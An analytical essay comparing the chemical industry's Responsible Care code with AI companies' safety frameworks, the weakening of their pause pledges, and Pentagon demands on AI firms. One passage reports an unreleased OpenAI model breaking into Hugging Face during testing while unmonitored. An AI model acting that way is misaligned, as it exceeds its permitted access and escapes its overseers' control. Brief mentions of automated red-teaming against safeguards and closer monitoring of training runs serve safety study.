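King and Lenox suggest how a code without penalties could make things worse. When the public turns against an industry, companies left to themselves respond differently. Some invest in cleaner plants, some hire a public relations firm and some do nothing. These differences help regulators, journalists and investors work out which companies need pressure.

Once every company has signed the same code, poor performers look more like good ones because they hold the same certificate. If a poor performer has an accident, it can show that it followed the accepted practice of its industry, which may help in court and with the public. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", and note that it works only while outsiders find it hard to measure what companies actually do.

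Such a code can fail because bad companies join it to hide among good ones, or because companies of any kind make less effort after joining. The evidence for both in Responsible Care is suggestive but not conclusive. Members polluted more than non-members from the start and improved more slowly afterwards, but some may have joined because they wanted help. King and Lenox allow that companies could adopt a code for show out of naivety as well as deceit.

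Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they all depend on, and they will all lose their livelihoods if the agreement fails. The chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can repair either by reducing pollution or by changing what people think about pollution, which is usually cheaper.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied both this programme and the chemical industry's, judged the nuclear one highly successful. It had fewer members, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its private assessment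 of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that codes need penalties, and that informed outsiders should impose them.

Legal force can help change what companies do even when they have a say in what the law means. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe Lauren Edelman's research on how American organisations responded to equal employment laws in the decades after the civil rights movement. The organisations changed their formal structure first and their practice later, and meanwhile had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.

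### Later evidence on Responsible Care

The main weakness of King and Lenox's study is that companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explain that this could bias the result in either direction. The code would look less effective than it was if companies joined to get advice because they were struggling to cut pollution, and more effective if they joined to get credit for cuts they were going to make anyway. They also distrust the figures King and Lenox used to estimate changes in plants' output, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of new output to old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

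They solved this by looking for things that would push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local political pressure. Joining the code now costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed there. If the code works, that plant should become cleaner than a similar one whose owner had no such reason to join.

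An early version of an analysis of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to their size, compared with similar plants outside the programme. The published version, with 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time, so the estimated increase was equal to about four years of average cuts.

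The method assumes that pressure on one of a company's plants doesn't affect pollution at its others. If Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise whether or not the company had joined the code, and the method would wrongly attribute the rise to the code. The increase is therefore less certain than the lack of improvement, which two quite different methods have found.

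Membership seems to have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and attracts news coverage, while a slow solvent leak does neither. If so, companies put the code into practice mainly where they had their own reasons to do so.

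The industry did not accept the criticism of its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the trade association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. Lenox told the paper that the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

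Outside certification of the whole programme became compulsory in 2005. This was close to what King and Lenox had recommended, and it let researchers test whether the lack of inspections had been the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

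Certification may still have helped despite these results. Members knew it was coming and may have changed before 2005, and serious accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But the results give reason to doubt that an audit will turn a weak code into a strong one, because an auditor who checks that a company has the management system the code requires can pass a company whose emissions have not changed.

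King remained optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal government report crediting his work with Lenox for directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also lists features that effective programmes share, including impartial checks and pressure from governments or campaigners to make members comply. Responsible Care adopted impartial checks, but the studies of certification give little reason to think they were enough.

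The programme still exists. In its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), the American Chemistry Council reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 plants and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Emissions of sulphur oxides per unit of output fell by 39%. As in the 1990s, members' emissions could have fallen without the code, and only a comparison with non-members would show how much the code contributed.

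### How much conformity there is

These cases could be picked selectively to suit an argument, so reviews of the whole literature ought to help. Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander's 2009 meta-analysis pooled the results of more than a hundred earlier studies. Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure each made organisations more likely to conform, but the effects were modest. Conforming organisations also tended to perform slightly better. This doesn't fit well with the idea that conformity makes organisations less efficient, though an average over so many studies could easily hide a difference between early and late adopters like the one seen in the hospitals.

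A meta-analysis also carries over the flaws of the studies it pools. Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein examined how researchers had used the 1983 paper and reported in 1999 that these researchers relied far too much on mimetic pressure. They tended to label the spread of a practice as imitation even where coercive or normative pressure would have explained it just as well. Beckert cites this work in arguing more broadly that the 1983 paper's influence led scholars to overemphasize convergence.

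Responsible Care shows how easily a requirement can be mistaken for imitation. Chemical companies had to adopt the code to stay in their trade association, but someone who had only a list of companies and adoption dates would see it spread among large, well-known producers and might conclude that they were copying each other.

Better evidence of imitation comes from inside companies. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study by Mary Still and David Strang, who followed a leading bank as it looked for practices to copy. The bank chose to copy very prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives. Copying the executives' former firms fits both theories, since the executives brought their past experience with them.

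Researchers have also disagreed about what should become similar. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that American school systems were more alike at the higher administrative levels than at those closer to the classroom. Meyer and Rowan would expect this, because formal structure can follow fashion more easily than teaching can. College textbooks were more alike in physics than in sociology. This could be because physics is a mature field with settled conventions, but physicists also agree more about physics than sociologists do about society, so their textbooks should be more alike anyway.

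Rachel Ashworth and two colleagues studied public organisations in Britain and found a lot of conformity when they defined it as complying with the pressure on the organisations, but much less when they defined it as the organisations becoming more alike. For example, if new government rules raised three councils' scores for good management from 20, 40 and 60 to 50, 70 and 90, all three would have complied, but the gaps between their scores would be the same as before.

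### Shares and amounts

The councils' scores have the same variance before and after the new rules, so variance decomposition would detect the change only as a year effect, and only if the data covered both dates. King and Lenox's relative score has a similar limitation because it compares each plant with its own branch of the industry in the same year. The average improvement is therefore zero by definition, even in a decade when emissions halved. They had to use total emissions to study the industry as a whole.

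A CEO effect is also limited because it is a percentage of total variance, which can change. The amount of variance associated with CEOs is that percentage multiplied by the total, so a larger percentage can be a smaller amount. For example, 40% of a variance of 10 is 4, while 15% of a variance of 100 is 15.

Suppose researchers score chemical companies from 0 to 100 on how safely they run their plants. At first the average is 40 and the variance is 100, and CEOs account for 15% of that variance. Then a strict law takes effect, and inspectors enforce it. Ten years later the average is 80, and the variance has fallen to 10 because nearly every company does most of what the law requires. CEOs now account for 40% of the variance.

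| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40 | 80 |
| Total variance | 100 | 10 |
| CEO share | 15% | 40% |
| Variance associated with CEOs | 15 | 4 |
| The same in points (its square root) | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Variance from everything else | 85 | 6 |

The law raised the typical company by 40 points, while the spread associated with CEOs is now about 2 points. CEOs' share of the variation rose only because the law reduced the other differences between companies even more than it reduced the differences between CEOs. A researcher who had only the later data would correctly report a CEO effect of 40%, one of the largest ever found, but might mistakenly conclude that leaders matter more than anything else in the industry.

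Both theories hold in this example. Institutional isomorphism explains why the companies' scores cluster around 80. Upper echelons theory may explain much of the difference between a company that scores 82 and one that scores 78.

The same arithmetic applies when companies diverge, and American profits are an example. *Isomorphism in Reverse* (2004), by Hambrick, Finkelstein and colleagues, argued that weaker institutional pressures had let companies in the same industry grow less alike. In Quigley and Hambrick's later figures, the standard deviation of return on assets rose from 3.7 points in 1950–1969 to 11.6 in 1990–2009, so the variance rose from about 14 to about 135.

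| Return on assets | 1950–1969 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 14 | 135 |
| Industry: share | 16.1% | 3.5% |
| Industry: amount | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| CEO: share | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| CEO: amount | 1.1 | 21 |

The share of variance attributed to CEOs doubled, while the amount grew about twentyfold. The amount of variance between industries also doubled, even though its share fell by more than three quarters, so the smaller share doesn't mean that a company's industry hardly mattered any longer. The share fell because variance among companies in the same industry grew much faster, from about 11 to about 127. A few extreme companies probably inflate the later figures, but outliers alone are unlikely to explain so much growth.

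This supports the claim that companies grew less alike, at least in their profits. It is weaker evidence that institutional pressures had eased, because faster technological change or more foreign competition could also have made profits diverge while companies kept adopting the same committees and codes. To tell whether those pressures had eased, researchers would need the average, the spread and the CEO share for the practices themselves, and they seldom have all three.

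Responsible Care shows why one measure of conduct is not enough. Every member of the association had adopted the code, so there was no variation in adoption among members for differences between CEOs to explain. But members' emissions still varied widely, even after King and Lenox controlled for size and line of business, which leaves plenty of room for leaders' influence.

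## The spread and weakening of AI safety frameworks

Each AI company writes its own safety framework and revises it when it likes, whereas the chemical companies all signed one code. Outsiders can therefore compare the texts in date order and see what a company did with a promise once keeping it looked burdensome.

### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed AI safety frameworks in 2023. Under such a framework, a company would state in advance which capabilities its current precautions could not handle, test its models for them, and hold back if a model developed one before better precautions were ready. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly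 requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised at the summit to publish frameworks in time for the next one, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later.

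In early February 2025, as the Paris summit approached, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks, and xAI published a draft. By December 2025, METR counted twelve in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The remaining three came from the American start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver and the chip maker NVIDIA. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework.

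Some well-known companies still had no AI safety framework in mid-2026. They included China's DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai and France's Mistral, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in each framework.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
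|---|---|
| Precautions when releasing a model | 12 |
| Oversight from inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

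(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

METR checked the frameworks of twelve companies for nine elements and found 89 of the 108 possible entries, or 82%. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine. The companies agree most on promises that are easy to word loosely, such as having some oversight. They agree less on halting work and on thorough testing, either of which could delay a product. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development, although all four had promised in Seoul to stop if necessary.

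By METR's count, the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and G42 published more than a year after Anthropic's include the same elements. Late adopters therefore do not look worse, unlike those in the hospital study, but METR recorded only whether each element was present.

The frameworks also cover much the same dangers. Eleven of the twelve cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks, counting Cohere's concern with malware. Only six cover AI that automates AI research. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, lists insecure code and illegal discrimination, harms that a corporate customer might be sued over.

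Even the wording of the frameworks is similar. Anthropic set a threshold at models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's equivalent refers to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and G42's refers to an individual with "only introductory biology experience".

Differences in the frameworks' details could matter more than their headings. OpenAI compares the help its model gives with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own added nothing unique, but OpenAI could not, because its baseline is fixed.

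In December 2025, researchers scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have had decades of practice, so it is unsurprising that the frameworks scored low. The median was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The more serious criticism was that the commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

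The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted every leading practice that at least one of the twelve already used. If the companies had copied one another thoroughly, the best score would be close to 54% and the worst would be higher than the actual 8%. They seem to have copied the headings and much of the vocabulary but not one another's best methods, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts.

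### Laws and governments

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the clearest case of coercive pressure. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its requirements are due to begin in 2027. In the European Union, a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree, among other things, to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

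These laws cannot explain why companies first published frameworks, because nearly all of the twelve had done so before any of their duties applied. According to the research group GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lauren Edelman found that employers' practices similarly influenced equal employment laws.

Governments affected when companies published their frameworks. Companies rushed to publish before the Paris summit, probably because of its deadline, though none faced a fine for missing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

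The EU code is voluntary, so it is a useful test of which companies conform when they can legally refuse. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

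Zuckerberg and Musk, the hardest leaders to remove, run the two companies that held out, as the theory of managerial discretion would suggest. But two companies are weak evidence, and Meta also had a commercial reason. Its strategy was to give away its models' weights, which makes it harder to control what happens after release.

Both companies did sign an agreement with their own government. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. DiMaggio and Powell would expect companies to give way to the government they depend on most. The accord was also less demanding. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution"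 crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

SB 53 may have unintentionally encouraged companies to weaken their safety frameworks. The law requires a company to comply with its own framework, so each firm promise in it creates a legal risk, which the company can reduce by promising less. Anthropic removed its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. The law probably was not the main reason, since only the timing links the two and Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document. But the incentive applies to every company the law covers.

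### Imitation and shared staff

Anthropic (2026) states that it wanted its safety policy to be an example that other companies might draw on. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind eight months after it. Nobody knew at the time which safety methods worked, so conditions favoured mimetic pressure.

A more recent case shows how hard it is to prove imitation. In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have been responding to the government. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House accord had called for similar steps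 across the industry.

Normative pressure probably explains much of the shared vocabulary. Anthropic's founders and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, all came from OpenAI. People who had worked on the same problems at the same company would have described a dangerous capability in similar terms even without reading each other's policies.

Amodei describes how hiring spreads safety practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is competitive pressure, because the rivals are losing staff, but it works only if AI researchers share a view of how a decent company behaves. Amodei gives no figures, and the story supports his case for building powerful AI at a safety-minded company, so his account is better evidence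 that the effect exists than of how large it is.

### Do companies do what they promised?

The best study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers an earlier set, which they made to the White House from July 2023. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to disclose their security measures, so some of those eleven may protect their weights without saying so publicly.

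The companies that signed first also tended to score higher than those that joined later, as Tolbert and Zucker's research on cities would suggest. But the first group included most of the largest AI developers, which had more staff to do the work and more journalists asking about it.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests with the safety margin it had promised. This doesn't look like decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, because a company that adopted its policy for show probably wouldn't audit itself so closely. But Anthropic dealt with the lateness partly by relaxing the rule. It extended the time allowed between rounds of testing from three months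 to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

Anthropic relaxed another rule in May 2025. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that version 2.2 stopped requiring one level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model. The change took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic first applied that level of protection to a new model. Relaxing a standard just before having to meet it allows a company to report full compliance, though the change may still be sensible.

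Other promises have led to real work. Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system at least as good at getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it paid to try. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. But Anthropic chose the goal, set the date and judged the result itself. The yearly outside review it has also promised will assess whether it followed its procedures, but not "substantive outcomes". The audits of Responsible Care had much the same limitation.

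OpenAI's record in 2026 is more mixed. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepares for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

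OpenAI also acted on one of its thresholds. Its framework reserves the label "Critical" for capabilities so dangerous that a model needs safeguards while still in development. In August 2026, when early signs suggested that a model called Astra might have reached that level in hacking, OpenAI paused its largest training run and about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, although this uses about 20% more computing power. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

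This is the best evidence so far that a framework can affect what a company does with its most valuable product. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, so the framework alone might not have been enough to slow the company down.

### How the pause pledges weakened

A pledge to pause is the costliest promise in a framework, and the leading companies have moved away from it in stages.

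| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Keeps its pledge, but notes that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | States that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pledge to pause regardless of what rivals do |
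| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Has "effectively voided" its earlier pledge, in the Future of Life Institute's judgement |
| By June 2026 | Meta | Has also retreated from its pledge, according to the same assessment |

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

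Anthropic argues that the public cares about the total risk from all AI companies, and that a careful company that pauses may leave AI development to careless ones. Suppose a careful company adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and two careless ones add 1 point each. If the careful company stops, the total falls from 2.2 to 2.0 points. But if its research and example had been lowering each careless company's risk by more than 0.1 points, and that benefit disappears, the total rises above 2.2.

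The argument is valid, but it assumes that a company loses its influence by pausing. A company that pauses training for three months can still publish safety research and lobby for laws. It loses influence only if the pause is long enough for customers and researchers to leave. The argument therefore supports limiting how long a company must pause alone better than it supports dropping the pledge.

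The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. The policy also effectively commits Anthropic to imitation, because if just one competitor adopts a better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

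Neither promise of delay covers the situation people fear most, a close race in which at least one company is careless. The pledge now applies where Anthropic would lose least by keeping it. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

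According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken its word. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long pressed for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its verdicts may therefore be harsher than those of other experts.

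The texts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks confirm the change, but the evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is weaker. Google DeepMind's first framework allowed it to put work on hold or take other precautions instead, so its pledge was never as firm as Anthropic's. In December 2025, METR still listed conditions for halting development in both companies' frameworks, and Meta's read "we will stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk. Either the two companies weakened their pledges in the following six months, or the institute's reviewers interpreted the same words more strictly than METR did.

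The two companies that had made their pledges conditional then both slowed down without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model follows human intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.

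This was decoupling in reverse. For a few months at least, two companies did more than their weakened policies promised.

### Imitation, competition or a change of mind

If the companies were imitating each other, one should have moved first and the others should have made similar changes. The dates partly fit this pattern. Anthropic added its note about reckless rivals six months before OpenAI added a comparable clause, and Anthropic's larger retreat came before the institute reported on Google DeepMind and Meta. Once the company best known for its pause pledge had dropped it, the others also had less to fear from doing the same. But the retreats took different forms. Anthropic and OpenAI added conditions about competitors, while Google DeepMind, according to the institute, left its pledge without force. None of the companies has cited another's retreat as its reason.

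Competition explains the weakening better than lost interest in safety or imitation does, mainly because the companies' frameworks grew longer and more detailed while their pause pledges shrank. Anthropic added public risk reports, outside reviews of them and a list of safety goals, none of which has to delay a product for long, but it removed the one promise that could delay one by months. A company that had lost interest in safety would have let the whole policy decay, and one copying its peers would have had no particular reason to single out that promise.

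Anthropic gave the same explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Companies have an obvious interest in blaming their rivals, so these statements are weaker evidence than which commitments the companies kept and which they dropped.

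Rivals existed in 2023 too, so an explanation based on competition must also account for why the pledges lasted as long as they did. They probably lasted because they required no sacrifice while dangerous capabilities were far off. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety framework. It had presumably started the rewrite well before then, but it could already anticipate the same tests.

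The pauses of 2026 count against the strongest version of this explanation. Before them, according to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic then slowed down alone, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised. Even so, it seems a leading company can delay for a few weeks despite competition. According to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI still maintains that a company can lose ground by holding back alone.

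A change in the leaders' values is the weakest explanation for the overall trend. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg ran these four companies both when they made their pledges and when they weakened them, apart from Altman's few days out of office in 2023. Their values would all have had to shift in the same direction within about two years. If each leader independently had a one in four chance of such a shift, the chance of all four shifting would be 1 in 256. A change in something they had in common, such as how close the race was, is far more likely. Amodei writes that his theory of how Anthropic does good "remains the same today".

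Upper echelons theory can apply even if the leaders' values did not change, though, and Amodei's reading of the race clearly affected the text. Under Anthropic's rules, he and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The compromise in version 3.4, with its separate lists and its scenarios about competitors, looks like the work of people who had thought hard about races. Another leader under the same pressure might have deleted the pledge entirely.

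Leaders may also matter more once a policy leaves them free to choose. No rule forced Amodei to delay the next model, and he said that no safety incident had prompted him to. But he was under pressure from people whose approval Anthropic had always relied on. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Amodei may have announced the delay because he sincerely wanted to slow down or because he needed to win back those critics.

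## Military and government demands on AI companies

Safety researchers wanted Anthropic to be more careful, but the Pentagon wanted it to drop existing limits. The American government can apply coercive pressure in more ways than most other organisations in the field because it buys AI models, regulates them and can block their release. In early 2026 it demanded unrestricted military use of the models. Anthropic refused, while its main rivals accepted. That summer the government wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models, and both complied.

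### Four companies loosen their rules

At the start of 2024, the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all excluded at least some military work. Within 13 months, each company had relaxed its rules, as its policies and announcements show.

| Date | Company | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | Bans uses that include "military and warfare" | Removes those words, but still tells users not to "develop or use weapons" |
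| June 2024 | Anthropic | Applies the same bans to everyone, including on weapons design and domestic surveillance | Lets selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis; the other bans remain |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | Bans the use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Exempts American defence and security agencies and their contractors |
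| February 4, 2025 | Google | Rules out weapons, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Deletes the list of applications it will not pursue |

By January 2026, Anthropic had gone further, and its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

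All four companies have loosened their limits on military use, as the Future of Life Institute says, but the institute overstates the earlier limits at Google and Anthropic when it says all four once banned military applications. Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military on things other than weapons, and Anthropic had banned particular uses, not military customers as such. xAI and Mistral had no such limits to loosen.

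The order of events fits imitation, but the content of the changes fits it less well. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that the companies dropped their limits "one after the other". Each change made the next one less embarrassing. But OpenAI rewrote its policy for all users, Anthropic and Meta made exceptions for chosen customers, and Google deleted a whole list. A company copying a rival would probably have borrowed more of the rival's approach.

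Dependence on the Pentagon explains little at this stage, because none of the four yet earned much from selling it AI models. The large agreements came in the summer of 2025, when the Pentagon offered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each. The companies may well have relaxed their rules in the hope of winning such work, but that is closer to competitive pressure than to dependence. Google already knew that its rules could lose it business. In 2018 it had withdrawn from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might have conflicted with its principles.

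The four decisions came within 13 months, probably because the companies were responding separately to the same changes. Their models had become useful to armies and intelligence agencies, and Washington was increasingly worried about China. Donald Trump's return to power can't explain the decisions, since three of them came before he won the election of November 2024. Meta and Google both justified their new rules by the need for democracies to lead in AI. Meta also had its own reason, because journalists had reported a few days earlier that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama.

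Upper echelons theory is a poor explanation here, at least for Google. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Demis Hassabis reportedly made it a condition that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. In 2025 he co-signed the post announcing Google's new principles. Either he had changed his mind, or, as the head of a subsidiary, he had too little discretion to keep insisting on that condition.

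### What the Pentagon wanted

The dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025 with talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

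Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can buy phone location records from a data broker, though it would need a warrant to demand them from a phone company. An analyst can study only a few people this way, but an AI model could study millions, and a promise to obey the law would not rule this out.

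Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say, and Parnell wrote that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*.

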